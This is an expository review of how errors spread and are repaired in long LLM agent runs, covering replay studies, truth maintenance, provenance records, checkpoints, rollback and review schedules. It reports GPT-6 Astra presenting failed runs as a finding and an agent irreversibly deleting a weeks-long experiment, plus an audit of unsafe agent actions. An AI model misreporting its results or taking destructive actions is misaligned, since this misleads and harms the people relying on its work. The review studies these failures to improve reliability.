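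The restored run diverged from the original at 9 of the 24 points at the 5% failure rate, and at 20 of them at the 20% rate. This happened because of the random numbers that determined when tools failed. A computer normally generates such numbers as a fixed sequence from a starting value, called a seed. The original run had already used part of the sequence, but the snapshot didn't record its position, so the restored run started again from the beginning. When the researchers also saved and restored this position, every restored run matched the original.

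At all 24 points, five restored copies of the snapshot agreed with each other because each started from the same wrong place in the sequence, so comparing them with one another would not have revealed the problem. Only a comparison with the original run, or with a run rebuilt by repeating all its earlier steps, exposed the difference.

None of these differences changed the final grade, because the script kept retrying a failed tool. A language model might abandon its plan after a tool fails, which could make the effect larger, but the test didn't measure this. Exact replay may also be impossible with a model that runs on another company's computers. In a small test of one such model, Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated requests with the same seed, and none of the four replies they could compare matched the original.

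Xia and colleagues raise the related problem that changing one step often changes every later message and tool result, so different replays can point to different causes. Running many continuations of each version and comparing their success rates reduces this problem, but it takes more computation than reading a transcript.

### What replay studies add

*Who&When Pro* replays a successful run up to a chosen step, inserts a single error and lets the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the data, a run is kept only if the error turns success into failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks, each with a known error. In methods that regenerate the whole run, the steps before the error can change too, which *Who&When Pro* describes as a weakness. Replaying those steps exactly avoids this.

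A run can fail after an inserted error even if the error didn't cause the failure. Suppose an agent would succeed 80% of the time if it continued from the same point without the error. If someone inserted 100 harmless errors and continued each run once, about 20 runs would fail anyway, and keeping only the failures would mislabel those 20 errors as decisive. Continuing each run several times without the error would show how large this problem is.

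*Who&When Pro* also can't show where agents' own errors usually enter, because its creators chose where to insert the errors it contains. It can't show how often errors are harmful either, because it leaves out those from which the agents recovered. It is more useful for testing whether a method can find a known error.

Other studies described by Pakhomov and Nijkamp restart runs that failed naturally. One, REFLECT, adds a message to the recorded conversation telling the agent how to repair a suspected error. For comparison, it also tries an uninformative message and a repair message at the wrong step, because any interruption might make an agent reconsider. Another study restarts agents at 590 points where software had summarised their history, and compares how they continue from the summary and from a fuller record. None of the replay studies that Pakhomov and Nijkamp discuss reports how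 closely its restored runs match the originals.

Models that only read the transcript are poor at finding the decisive step. Qi and colleagues tested seven models by direct prompting. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found the exact step 31% of the time on average across seven sets of runs. On the long coding runs, no model exceeded 17.4%. The team's own method, which tracks whether the agent repairs each error, raised the average to 34% and the result on coding runs to 24%.

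The consequences of an error can look worse than the error itself, which may explain some of the difficulty of locating it. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, show a run in which an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant page. Its later attempts to recover also went wrong. A method that scores each step separately may identify one of those attempts as the error. Restoring the run to just before that attempt would leave the agent on the wrong page.

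Their method therefore assigns some of the blame for a suspicious step to the earlier steps it relied on. It estimates that reliance from the model's *attention*, which measures how much the model draws on each part of its context. With a 9-billion-parameter model, the method found the exact step in 48% of a test sample of CaptainAgent runs and 34% of the longer Magentic-One runs. The best competing methods found it in 40% and 22% with the same model. Attention is only an indirect sign of reliance, and the method still missed the exact step in more than half the runs in both sets.

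### Longer runs and newer models

The failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied had a median of only 27 steps. In longer runs, a false belief can waste far more effort. Wang and colleagues cite a simulated vending-machine business in which a single run can exceed 20 million tokens, although individual decisions are simple. Every model tested had some runs that went off course because the model misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop.

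In another documented case, an agent renamed its own account to a colleague's name, then waited for that colleague to answer a question it had sent to someone else. Two of the results it received contained evidence of what had gone wrong. Of its 98 actions, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. For most of the run, its false belief that it had asked the right person led only to more waiting. The agent lost more time the longer it waited, but the error did not become much harder to correct, since it could have resent the message at any point.

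An error in a research project can take more work to undo. The research group Epoch AI tests models on work that its own staff do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but limited the number of tokens they could use too strictly, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although the missing answers were a visible warning. To correct that finding, someone would have to raise the limit, repeat the affected runs, analyse the results again and revise any conclusions that relied on the first set.

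Epoch AI's next round of tests covered GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and four other models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. This result doesn't show where errors entered or locked in, or whether the newest models commit themselves as early as the 2025 models did.

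## Recording what each claim depends on

After finding the decisive error in a run, a reviewer still has to find everything that depends on it. In the market example, a search for the false figure missed two of the claims built on it, while deleting everything downstream would have discarded a sound claim. Decades ago, computer scientists developed ways to avoid both mistakes in programs that reason from explicit rules. Their methods require a complete record of what each claim depends on, which is hard to get from a language model.

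### Truth maintenance

Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a program that tracks another program's conclusions. It stores each claim with its *justifications*, which are lists of claims that together are enough to support it. The system labels a claim *in* if it has at least one valid justification and *out* if it has none. A source stays *in* until somebody withdraws it.

In the market example, C1 has one justification, the website S1. C2 also has one, which is C1. C3 has one that combines C1 with the company accounts, S3. C4 has two, because either C3 or the regulator's inquiry, S4, would be enough. If somebody withdraws S1, the system can update the labels in four steps:

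1. It labels S1 out.
2. It follows the justifications forward from S1 and marks every claim it reaches as undecided. These are C1, C2, C3 and C4.
3. It looks for undecided claims with a justification made up entirely of claims that are in. S4 is in, so C4 is in again.
4. When it can restore no more claims, it labels the rest out. These are C1, C2 and C3.

A claim that is out may still be true. The system has no justification for the claim that the largest firm holds 25% of the market, but it has none for the opposite claim either. It keeps the claims that are out, with their justifications, so if somebody later confirms S1, it can restore all three claims without repeating the work.

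The second step prevents circular support. Suppose the agent later notes that if a 10% share brings in $800 million, the whole market must be worth $8 billion, and records C2 as a second justification for C1. When somebody withdraws S1, a system without this step would keep C1 because C2 is accepted, and C2 because C1 is accepted. Marking both as undecided first prevents either from supporting the other until something outside the loop supports one of them. Two review articles that cite each other for a figure could keep it in circulation by the same circular support after the original source is withdrawn.

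A justification can also require that some claim be out. For example, the agent could accept the website's figure only while it has no audited one. If it then added an audited figure, C1 would become out, even though nobody had withdrawn anything. This could help with the unchecked assumptions that caused many of the decisive errors in Zhao and colleagues' terminal runs, because each assumption would come with a condition for dropping it. But the agent would first have to notice that it was making an assumption.

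### Storing the assumptions behind each claim

Doyle's system holds one consistent set of beliefs at a time, and has to relabel its claims to consider another. To avoid this, de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, labelled each claim with the smallest sets of assumptions from which it follows. For example, given assumptions S1, S3 and S4, claims C1 and C2 might follow from {S1}, C3 from {S1, S3}, and C4 from either {S1, S3} or {S4}. To find which claims lose support without S1, one crosses out every set that contains it. C1, C2 and C3 then have no sets left, but C4 still follows from {S4}.

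The system computes a conclusion's label by combining the labels of the claims used to derive it. In one of de Kleer's examples, *x* + *y* = 1 holds under the assumptions {A, B} or {B, C, D}, and *x* = 1 holds under {A, C} or {D, E}. Together they imply that *y* = 0. Joining each set from the first label with each set from the second gives four candidates: {A, B, C}, {A, B, D, E}, {A, B, C, D} and {B, C, D, E}. The system drops {A, B, C, D} because {A, B, C} is enough. It also drops {A, B, D, E} because it has already recorded that A, B and E contradict one another. The label for *y* = 0 is therefore {A, B, C} or {B, C, D, E}.

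Recording contradictory sets lets the system work with conflicting sources. Suppose the research agent also finds a bank's estimate of $5 billion, S5. S1 and S5 can't both be right, so the system records {S1, S5} as contradictory. It can still store two conclusions about the largest firm, a 25% share under {S1, S3} and a 40% share under {S3, S5}. The agent doesn't have to choose between the sources early, and if it later rejects one, it already has the conclusion that follows from the other.

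A record of dependence also saves work when an attempt fails. De Kleer gives a puzzle with three choices between 0 and 1, each leading to a lengthy calculation. Trying all eight combinations from scratch takes 24 calculations. Returning to the most recent choice after each failure takes 14, but some of these repeat earlier work, and the most recent choice may have had nothing to do with the failure. If the system records which choices each result and contradiction depended on, it needs only six calculations, one for each value of each choice.

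But labels can become very long. If a claim needs ten premises, and either of two sources can support each premise, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, smallest sets of sources that support the claim. Doyle's system would need only 21 justifications for the same structure, two for each premise and one for the claim, but would have to do more work when somebody withdrew a source.

### Provenance as algebra

Database researchers have a compact way to write the same information. A *provenance polynomial* gives each source a symbol, multiplies the symbols when a result needs all of those sources, and adds them when any one is enough. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen, 2011) explains the notation with a table of five employees in two departments. A query that lists the departments returns the first if any of its three employees is in the table, so its polynomial is *p*₁ +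 *p*₂ + *p*₃. The second department's polynomial is *r*₁ + *r*₂. Deleting an employee sets their symbol to zero. When both *r*₁ and *r*₂ are zero, the second department disappears from the list.

In the market example, C4 = S1·S3 + S4, and setting S1 to zero gives the same result as the two earlier methods:

| Claim | Smallest sets of assumptions | Polynomial | With S1 = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | {S1} | S1 | 0 |
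| C2 | {S1} | S1 | 0 |
| C3 | {S1, S3} | S1·S3 | 0 |
| C4 | {S1, S3} or {S4} | S1·S3 + S4 | S4 |

*Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (2022) proves that this shortcut is exact for Datalog, a language in which rules can refer back to their own results. The polynomial has one term for each way of deriving a claim from original facts. Setting a deleted fact to zero removes every derivation that used it and leaves the terms that recalculating without the fact would produce. Each derivation must end in original facts, so two claims that support only each other have no derivation and a polynomial of zero.

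Polynomials also show when apparently separate support comes from one source. Suppose two reviews take a figure from S1, and a later paper can rely on either review for it. The polynomial for the figure in the later paper is S1 + S1, or 2·S1. The 2 is the number of routes to the source, similar to a count of citation paths, and setting S1 to zero removes both routes. Two independent sources would give S1 + S5, which stays nonzero if either one is set to zero.

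The same record can show which claims are at risk before anyone proves a source wrong. Suppose the sources are independent, with a 30% chance that S1 is sound, 99% for S3 and 90% for S4. C3 then has a 30% chance of sound support, because it needs both S1 and S3. C4 has a 93% chance, which falls only to 90% if S1 is false. So an agent with time to check one source before relying on C3 should check S1.

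Totals and averages need something more, because deleting a source changes their value without removing them. Suppose a department's three salaries are 20, 10 and 15. If the third employee leaves, the total falls from 45 to 30. A list of every possible total would need seven entries for three employees and more than a million for twenty. Amsterdamer and colleagues instead attach a symbol for its source to each value and write the total as *p*₁⊗20 + *p*₂⊗10 + *p*₃⊗15, so that setting *p*₃ to zero gives the new total. Researchers could update a meta-analysis stored in a similar way as soon as a journal retracted a trial, whereas the VITALITY researchers first had to reconstruct thousands of published results.

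Ordinary database software doesn't keep these polynomials by default, but *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025) obtains them without replacing the software, by rewriting the queries that users send to the database. This works because a query, unlike a prompt to a language model, specifies exactly how its inputs are combined.

### Recording what happened in a workflow

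Most records of agents' work list events without showing which sources are jointly necessary and which are alternatives. The usual vocabulary for such records is W3C's PROV model, which has three kinds of element. An *entity* is a thing such as a file or a claim, an *activity* is an event such as a calculation, and an *agent* is the person, organisation or program responsible. An activity *used* some entities, an entity *was generated by* an activity, and one entity *was derived from* another. In the market example, a calculation used C1 and S3 and generated C3, so C3 was derived from both.

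These basic relations don't show whether a claim needs both of its inputs or either one alone. C4 was derived from C3 and S4, but the arrows don't show that S4 would have been enough by itself. A search forward from S1 therefore finds all four claims, and someone has to check which are still supported without S1. This is much better than searching a report for "$8 billion", but it leaves more work than a polynomial would.

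*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extended the PROV model to language-model agents by adding prompts, responses, model calls and tool uses. A programmer marks each tool with one extra line of code and sends model calls through a wrapper. The software then automatically records inputs and outputs, along with details such as the model's name and settings.

The test case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors collect data as the printer builds each layer, and a physics model predicts how different settings would affect later layers. An agent based on GPT-4o then chooses a setting, using the predictions' scores and its own earlier decisions. A print can have thousands of layers, and a bad choice can therefore affect every layer after it.

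The case shows that one graph can connect a decision to the sensor data, prompt and earlier decisions behind it. Souza and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary, and the live link between the sensors and the simulation was still in development. They didn't measure whether tracing led to faster or better repairs. Tracing may not help much with repairs here, because each decision feeds into the next. If the choice at layer 40 is bad, every later layer depends on it, and the graph isn't needed to identify those layers. The graph would be more useful for finding where the problem started.

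Few systems keep a record this broad. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 71 works related to tracing what agents do. Some agent frameworks produce detailed logs but don't check whether a claim has support. Tools that check claims mostly compare final answers with retrieved documents and ignore the agent's memory and actions. Security systems follow untrusted data into tool calls but often don't link claims to evidence. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests the whole chain from source to outcome. The survey started from 15 chosen works and followed citations, so it could have missed systems that do more.

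### Repeating only the affected work

Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, tested whether an agent workflow can use a record of dependencies to limit how much work it redoes. In the system, called MATRIX, language models read documents and propose decisions. Ordinary software records which rules and facts each decision relied on, and keeps a task open until it has the required evidence. Salas wrote the test cases and ran most of them with Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft.

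In one case, a company was approving a new supplier and had completed six tasks when a privacy rule changed. The new rule affected the evidence for only one task. MATRIX, which records dependencies, repeated only that task, while a comparison system without such a record repeated all six. Over three runs, MATRIX repeated 3 tasks and the comparison system repeated 18, and both ended with everything up to date.

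The saving was sixfold because Salas chose a change that affected one task in six. Salas also told the system in advance which tasks depended on the rule. The case therefore shows that the software can use a correct record of dependencies, but it doesn't show whether anyone could compile one for a real company.

Another test compared citations on five questions about company policy, with three runs each. MATRIX and an ordinary search-and-answer system both chose the expected action in all 15 runs. In six runs, the ordinary system cited a document that didn't govern the decision. The better of two versions of MATRIX never did, though it needed 36 calls to the model, compared with 30 for the ordinary system. All six bad citations came from two questions to which no policy applied. Anyone who later used those citations to find decisions affected by a policy change would have reviewed some that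 didn't depend on that policy.

MATRIX also seemed to preserve what depended on what much better than summaries did. When a long history had to be shortened, a model given MATRIX's records correctly identified everything connected with a correction in all 40 runs of each of three tests. A model given a summary did so in 1, 7 and 0 of the 40 runs. But the records were about 5,600 tokens long, while the summaries were limited to 800 or 400, so much of the difference could be due to length. In a later test, a summary preserved the current state of the work as well as MATRIX did.

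Software can apply a rule about evidence perfectly even when the rule is wrong. Salas's least encouraging result involved a rule for detecting missing documents, which had raised no false alarms on Salas's own test cases. Salas then had separate language-model agents write and review 30 new sets of documents. The rule correctly blocked all 23 incomplete sets but also blocked all seven complete ones, so it did no better than a rule that blocks everything. After a repair, it still blocked 17 of 20 complete sets in a different collection.

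### Citations that state their purpose

Researchers have proposed similar records for scientific papers. A *typed citation* states why the author cited the source, with the reason chosen from a standard list that includes using it as evidence, using its method and disputing it. After a retraction, someone could start with the papers that used the retracted work as evidence or used its method. This could save a lot of reading, since most citations of retracted papers in Hsiao and Schneider's data were in introductions and discussions.

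Other formats record individual claims. A *micropublication* can link a statement to the data, methods and other statements that support or challenge it. A *nanopublication* contains one machine-readable claim, along with where the claim came from and who published it. A database of nanopublications could list every claim that depends on a particular source, even when several claims come from the same paper.

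Leung, Kuhn and Dumontier tried this in *Representing Physician Suicide Claims as Nanopublications* (2022). They took claims about the suicide rate of American doctors from several kinds of media and linked them into a citation network. Such claims are a good test of the format because the stated rate can change as journalists and researchers repeat it. The study is a weaker test of whether the format would work in ordinary publishing, because the researchers encoded other people's claims themselves.

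The main problem is that few authors use these formats. Authors have to do the extra work, while the benefit goes mostly to people who may need to trace a claim years later. Partial adoption would also leave many chains with gaps. If half of all authors labeled their citations by type, independently of one another, only one in eight chains of three citations would be fully labeled. Language models could label the citations in existing papers, but those labels would be guesses about why an author cited a source.

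Typed citations would also contain their authors' mistakes. Hundreds of articles cited critiques of the Hawthorne effect as if they supported it. If those authors had been asked for a citation type, they would presumably have chosen "supports". But the error would have been easier to find, because a search could list every paper that cited a known critique as support.

### Machine-checked proofs

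Mathematics comes closest to a complete record of what each claim depends on. A *proof assistant* is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. A proof can use an earlier theorem only by referring to it, so the program can work out exactly which theorems and assumptions each result rests on. If somebody removes a theorem, the proofs that used it fail when the program checks them again.

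This now works for very large bodies of mathematics. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math announced a machine-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof ran to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, did the work in 24 days. They found errors in the published arguments, mostly minor. Human readers would struggle to trace what else an error affected across so many pages, but a proof assistant can do this automatically.

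A proof assistant can't check whether a formal definition captures what mathematicians meant by it. It also records only the proof somebody wrote, not others that might exist. If C4 were a theorem that somebody had proved only from C3, and C3 failed, the program would correctly report that the proof of C4 had failed too. But C4 might still be true, because another proof from S4 was possible.

Proof assistants restrict what counts as a reason. A mathematician may discover a theorem through a false analogy, but the proof can't rest on that analogy unless it appears as a step. The main difficulty with language models is that when one writes a market report, for example, nothing ensures that its stated reasons are enough to support its conclusions.

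### Recorded and actual influence

The main objection to relying on provenance in agent systems is that a log can show which text a model received, and which sources it cited, but not which of them affected what it wrote. Wang and colleagues make this distinction in their survey by sorting recorded links according to their origin:

- The surrounding software records *instrumented* links, for example that a step used a file.
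- A person or another model works out *inferred* links afterwards.
- The agent itself reports *declared* links, such as its citations or its stated reasons for an action.

They consider declared links the weakest, because a model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on a memory entry it never mentions. Its written reasoning is also generated text, not a direct record of how it reached the answer.

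Instrumented links are more reliable, but they usually include too much. If the software records everything in the model's context as an input, it will list each claim written late in a run as depending on nearly everything before it. Withdrawing S1 would then mean rechecking almost the whole report. Instrumented links can also miss a dependency, because a model might produce the $8 billion figure from its training without opening any document.

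Recording too many joint sources is usually safer than recording too few, but alternatives need more careful checking. If the agent records only the company accounts as the basis of C3, writing S3 instead of S1·S3, then setting S1 to zero leaves the false 25% share in place. The same happens if the agent records C3 as S1·S3 + S6 when S6 doesn't support C3. An unnecessary source in a product is less harmful because it only makes someone recheck a sound claim.

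One response is to rerun a step without a source and see whether the result changes. Wang and colleagues recommend prioritizing this ability, and careful human judgements of whether sources support claims, over more detailed logs. Logging every token would take more storage but wouldn't show what influenced the model.

Reruns take a lot of compute, though, and removing one source at a time can mislead. If the agent has both C3 and S4, it will probably still write C4 when either one is missing, so C4 would seem to depend on neither. Only removing both would reveal the dependence. With ten sources, there are ten ways to remove one, 45 ways to remove two, and 1,024 combinations in all. Because a model's answers vary, each combination also needs several runs. This is practical for a few important conclusions, but not for every sentence in a long report.

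A response that takes less work is to reject claims and actions that have no source. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) introduces ProvenanceGuard, which does this for tool calls. Before an agent acts, language models check whether the choice of tool and the values passed to it can be traced to the user's request, the tool's documentation or earlier results. They also check whether the request could reasonably mean something else. For example, ProvenanceGuard should stop an agent from sending Daniel $30 when the user wanted to request $30 from him.

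She and colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with simply asking a model to judge each action, using 11 models. On runs that contained an action the user hadn't intended, the average error rate fell from 44.3% to 2.1% on one benchmark and from 32.4% to 18.7% on another. On the second benchmark, ProvenanceGuard also interrupted fewer successful runs, 13.0% compared with 31.2%. That is still about one in eight, and the extra checks take time and computation.

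This kind of rule can reject made-up values, but it wouldn't have caught the error in the market example. The agent found the $8 billion figure on a website, so the figure and every claim calculated from it have a source.

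## Tests of rollback, rechecking and repair

A record of dependencies shows which work an error has affected, but the agent still has to undo and redo that work. The least selective method is rollback, in which the software saves the state of the run at certain points, called checkpoints, and returns to one of them when something goes wrong. Rollback doesn't require a record of dependencies, because it removes everything after the checkpoint, including any sound work.

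### What a checkpoint has to save

*Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into its context and the changes it has made in the outside world. Software can always restore the context by cutting the conversation back to an earlier message, but how much of the outside world it can restore depends on what the agent did there.

A coding agent usually works in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and running programs, and a checkpoint needs to save both. Suppose an agent loads a data file into a running program and then edits the file. If a rollback restores only the program to an earlier state, the data it loaded may not match the file on disk. Restoring only the files can cause a similar mismatch. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *DeltaBox* that two popular coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, reset their files with Git but don't restore running programs.

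Copying a whole sandbox is slow and mostly unnecessary. In the code-repair runs that Dong and colleagues analysed, an average step changed 12.2% of the programs' memory and about 0.005% of the files. Their system, DeltaBox, therefore saves only changes. At each checkpoint it freezes the current layer of files and adds an empty layer on top to hold later edits, so rolling back the files only requires switching layers. It also keeps a frozen copy of the running program, from which it can quickly start a new running copy.

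| Method | Average time to save | Average time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files, then rerun all earlier commands | 0.31 s | 14.2 s |
| Firecracker virtual machine with a disk snapshot | 0.65 s | 2.57 s |
| Saved program memory with copied files | 0.57 s | 0.61 s |
| CubeSandbox | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
| E2B | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

At these speeds, saving an agent's state before each of 40 actions and rolling back once would take about 43 seconds with E2B and less than half a second with DeltaBox. The difference matters most for agents that explore many alternatives and backtrack constantly. Dong and colleagues measured speed on recorded runs, so their results don't show whether faster checkpoints help agents solve more tasks. Copying a program's memory should also preserve its place in a sequence of random numbers, which the snapshots tested by Pakhomov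 and Nijkamp didn't record.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks, yet the benchmark scored the run as a success. A checkpoint could have restored the directory, but a copy on the same disk would have taken up the space the agent was trying to free. An audit of 2,518 runs in the same paper found 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible.

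### Actions outside the sandbox

Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint doesn't undo the messages it has sent or the payments it has made. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, notes that such actions often can't truly be undone because the agent doesn't control the systems they affect. A restored agent may also repeat one of these actions because it no longer remembers taking it.

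The usual remedy is a *compensating action*, which cancels the effect of an earlier action, as a refund cancels a payment. The idea comes from a 1987 database technique called the *saga*, which splits a long transaction into short ones and pairs each with an action that undoes it.

In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) apply this technique to agents. In their example, an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't book a car. RAC logs every tool call. If the fault looks temporary, it retries the car booking. It then prompts a language model for another way to book the car. If that also fails, RAC works backwards through the log, using the saved confirmation references to cancel the hotel and then the flight. It uses this order because later actions may depend on earlier ones. Finally, it reports to the agent what it has undone.

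Perera and colleagues report that, on complex problems, methods in which a language model plans the recovery used at least 1.5 to 8 times as much time and as many tokens as RAC. One such method, *SagaLLM* (2025), uses a dependency graph to order its compensating actions. The time and token figures don't measure how many mistakes RAC can undo.

If RAC can't find an undo action for a tool, it assumes the tool has no side effects, so it might treat a sent email as harmless. It also starts only when a tool reports an error or a user-written check fails, so if an agent successfully books a hotel in the wrong city, RAC won't cancel the booking unless somebody has written a check for that. Compensation can also be incomplete, since the hotel may charge a cancellation fee.

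Another approach is to delay outside actions. *Janus* (2026) describes several systems that do this. One, Cordon, holds actions in an outbox and checks the whole task before releasing any. This gives the agent more time to notice a mistake, but it doesn't suit tasks in which the next step depends on a reply.

### Why a restored agent can fail again

Restoring an agent to a point before its mistake also restores the context that preceded the mistake, so the agent may well repeat it. In the market example, an agent restored to the moment before it found the trade website would probably run the same search and find the same website.

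*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents RIR, a method that returns an agent to an earlier checkpoint but lets it keep notes from the abandoned attempt. A reviewer reads the run and decides whether the agent should continue or go back. To go back, the system finds the part of the run that probably contains the error, then chooses the latest checkpoint in that part at which the cause of the failure is absent. This preserves as much sound work as possible. Before restoring the checkpoint, the system records what the attempt revealed about the environment, how far the agent got and why it failed. The notes leave out the agent's current situation, because "I have the key" would be false if the agent had picked up the key after the checkpoint.

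The researchers tested the parts separately on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, with the model DeepSeek-V3.

| Method | Tasks solved | Steps per task | Extra model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery method | 67.9% | not given | not given |
| Rollback only | 69.4% | 46.7 | 11.8 |
| Notes only | 70.5% | 36.5 | 8.1 |
| Rollback and notes | 76.8% | 42.4 | 9.9 |

The percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 271. On that basis, rollback alone solved only four more tasks than no recovery method, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rollback with notes solved 20 more than rollback alone, which is harder to explain by chance.

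RIR also raised the average success rate across three benchmarks by 4.6 to 7.8 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with using no recovery method. It had the highest success rate of the methods tested in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark. A method that uses only notes did slightly better in the ninth.

Rollback can also make results worse. GA-Rollback, an earlier method, averaged 47.7% with DeepSeek-V3, compared with 62.9% without any recovery method. On ScienceWorld it rolled back about three times per task, while RIR did so about once. Every method had the same step limit, so each unnecessary rollback left fewer steps for the task.

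In some of the failures in the 95-run study, a restored agent would probably have followed the same faulty plan. Notes may help with failures like these, but only if the reviewer recognises that the plan is at fault.

### Editing a run and continuing it

After a rollback, RIR relies on the agent to use its notes. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, instead change the message or plan that seems to have caused the failure. DoVer works in four steps:

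1. A language model divides a failed run into attempts, each beginning with a new plan.
2. For each attempt, it suggests which step went wrong and why.
3. It rewrites the plan or the lead agent's instruction at that step.
4. The software restores the saved state at that step, inserts the new text and lets the agents continue.

The researchers ran the last step three times for each edit. With Magentic-One, one of the two systems in the Who&When collection, 17.6% of the continued runs succeeded on each of two harder task sets, and 27.5% succeeded on an easier set. With a different system working on mathematics problems, 49.0% succeeded.

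These rates don't show how much the edits helped, because Ma and colleagues didn't compare them with continuing from the same point using the original text.

The DoVer paper compares its method with two that criticise a run after it has ended. Neither rescued any of the 26 failed cases in one of the harder sets. This suggests that intervening near the error works better, but DoVer also had more attempts. It restarted each case from about four points, three times from each, whereas one of the other methods only revised the final answer and the other gave the agents one extra round.

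DoVer can sometimes show that a diagnosis was wrong. In one run, its diagnosis was that a web-browsing agent had failed to find a data file, although the agent had already opened it. Telling the agent to open the file didn't help, so the researchers rejected the diagnosis. Ma and colleagues also found that different edits could each repair the same run, which supports the view that some failures have no single decisive error.

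Between 29% and 67% of the tests on Magentic-One were inconclusive, often because the agents couldn't follow the new instruction. DoVer told one agent to jump to the end of an article, but the agent could scroll only one page at a time. After the researchers gave the agent a tool for jumping to the end and improved its handling of PDFs, DoVer solved three of the inconclusive cases.

### Choosing among finished runs

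Repairing a run requires finding a suitable step to change, and language models are poor at this. Rahman and colleagues asked six models to find the first mistake in failed runs. The best found the exact step in 26.8% of software engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. On the software runs, GPT-5.5 was exactly right 21.9% of the time but within three steps 48.7% of the time. Rolling back to slightly before the mistake can be good enough, because the agent only has to repeat a few extra steps, but rolling back to a point after it leaves the mistake in the restored state.

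Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to judge each step of a run, then used it to choose the best of several complete runs of the same task, without repairing any of them.

| Benchmark | Runs to choose from per task | Success of one run | Success with Scout choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5 | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | about 3 | 75.6% | 78.0% |
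| BixBench (biological data analysis) | 16 | 50.1% | 53.2% |

The runs used to train Scout came mostly from terminal tasks, which may explain why it helped most on those tasks. Scout had no training on BixBench, so its smaller gain there is a better guide to how it would do on unfamiliar work.

This approach avoids entrenchment because an error and everything built on it can stay in a run that nobody uses. It requires several complete runs per task, fails if every run contains the same error, and is unsuitable if the runs send messages or make payments.

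### When to check

Checking a claim early should make it easier to correct. If the research agent compares the $8 billion figure with another source before using it, it has only one number to change, whereas after writing the report it also has to reconsider C2, C3 and C4. But an agent that checks everything may never finish, and each check can be wrong.

Checks against something outside the model seem especially useful. In Rahman and colleagues' software engineering runs, agents overlooked their first mistake 76% of the time but still solved the task 72% of the time, apparently because failing tests exposed the problem. In computer-use runs, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. The tasks differed in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of feedback. Serval's counting experiment is more direct evidence, since regularly supplying the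 true count corrected every run.

The test of RIR on ScienceWorld compared several review schedules. Under the adaptive schedule, the reviewer rates the urgency of the next review from 0 to 1, and the system waits

4 + 4(1 − urgency)

steps before reviewing again. The wait is therefore eight steps when the run looks sound and four when it looks doubtful.

| When reviews happen | Tasks solved | Reviews per task | Rollbacks per task | Extra model calls per task |
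|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the agent asks | 73.4% | 3.7 | 0.86 | 6.3 |
| At fixed intervals | 74.5% | 6.1 | 0.51 | 7.6 |
| At adaptive intervals | 72.3% | 6.1 | 0.54 | 7.8 |
| When asked and at fixed intervals | 69.0% | 7.8 | 1.17 | 11.3 |
| When asked and at adaptive intervals | 76.8% | 7.1 | 0.92 | 9.9 |

The schedule with the most reviews and rollbacks solved the fewest tasks, so more checking doesn't necessarily help. The top two schedules differed by only six tasks out of 271, too few to tell which is better. Reviewing only when the agent requested it took about half as many reviews as the top-scoring schedule and solved nearly as many tasks.

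Frequent reviews might do harm partly because they can raise false alarms. If each review of a sound run has a 10% chance of wrongly triggering a rollback, seven independent reviews will trigger at least one in 52% of sound runs. In Rahman and colleagues' tests, about two in five of the software runs that GPT-5.5 flagged as failures were correct. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged far fewer runs but missed about two thirds of the failures.

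Checking only the last step will often find nothing. In 84% of the failed software engineering and computer-use runs, the final step looked correct by itself. Reviewing the whole run can find more, and Scout shows that this can be useful when there is another run to choose. If there isn't, the agent has to repair or repeat whatever depends on the error. None of these studies compared early, periodic and final checks on the same tasks, so they don't show which schedule is best.

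### Summaries that replace the history

When software repeatedly summarises an agent's history, each new summary can copy mistakes from the last. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, measured how a new summary affects an agent's next few actions. They used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps where an agent can usually look up lost information again.

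Researchers rebuilt the state of the apps at 590 points where the software had written a new summary to replace recent messages, then continued the run for up to five actions. Some continuations used the new summary, while others kept the messages. On the first action, the new summary caused about 11 more blocked or failed actions per 100 continuations. Repeated actions also increased, especially from the second action onwards. The agents seem to have lost track of what they had already done.

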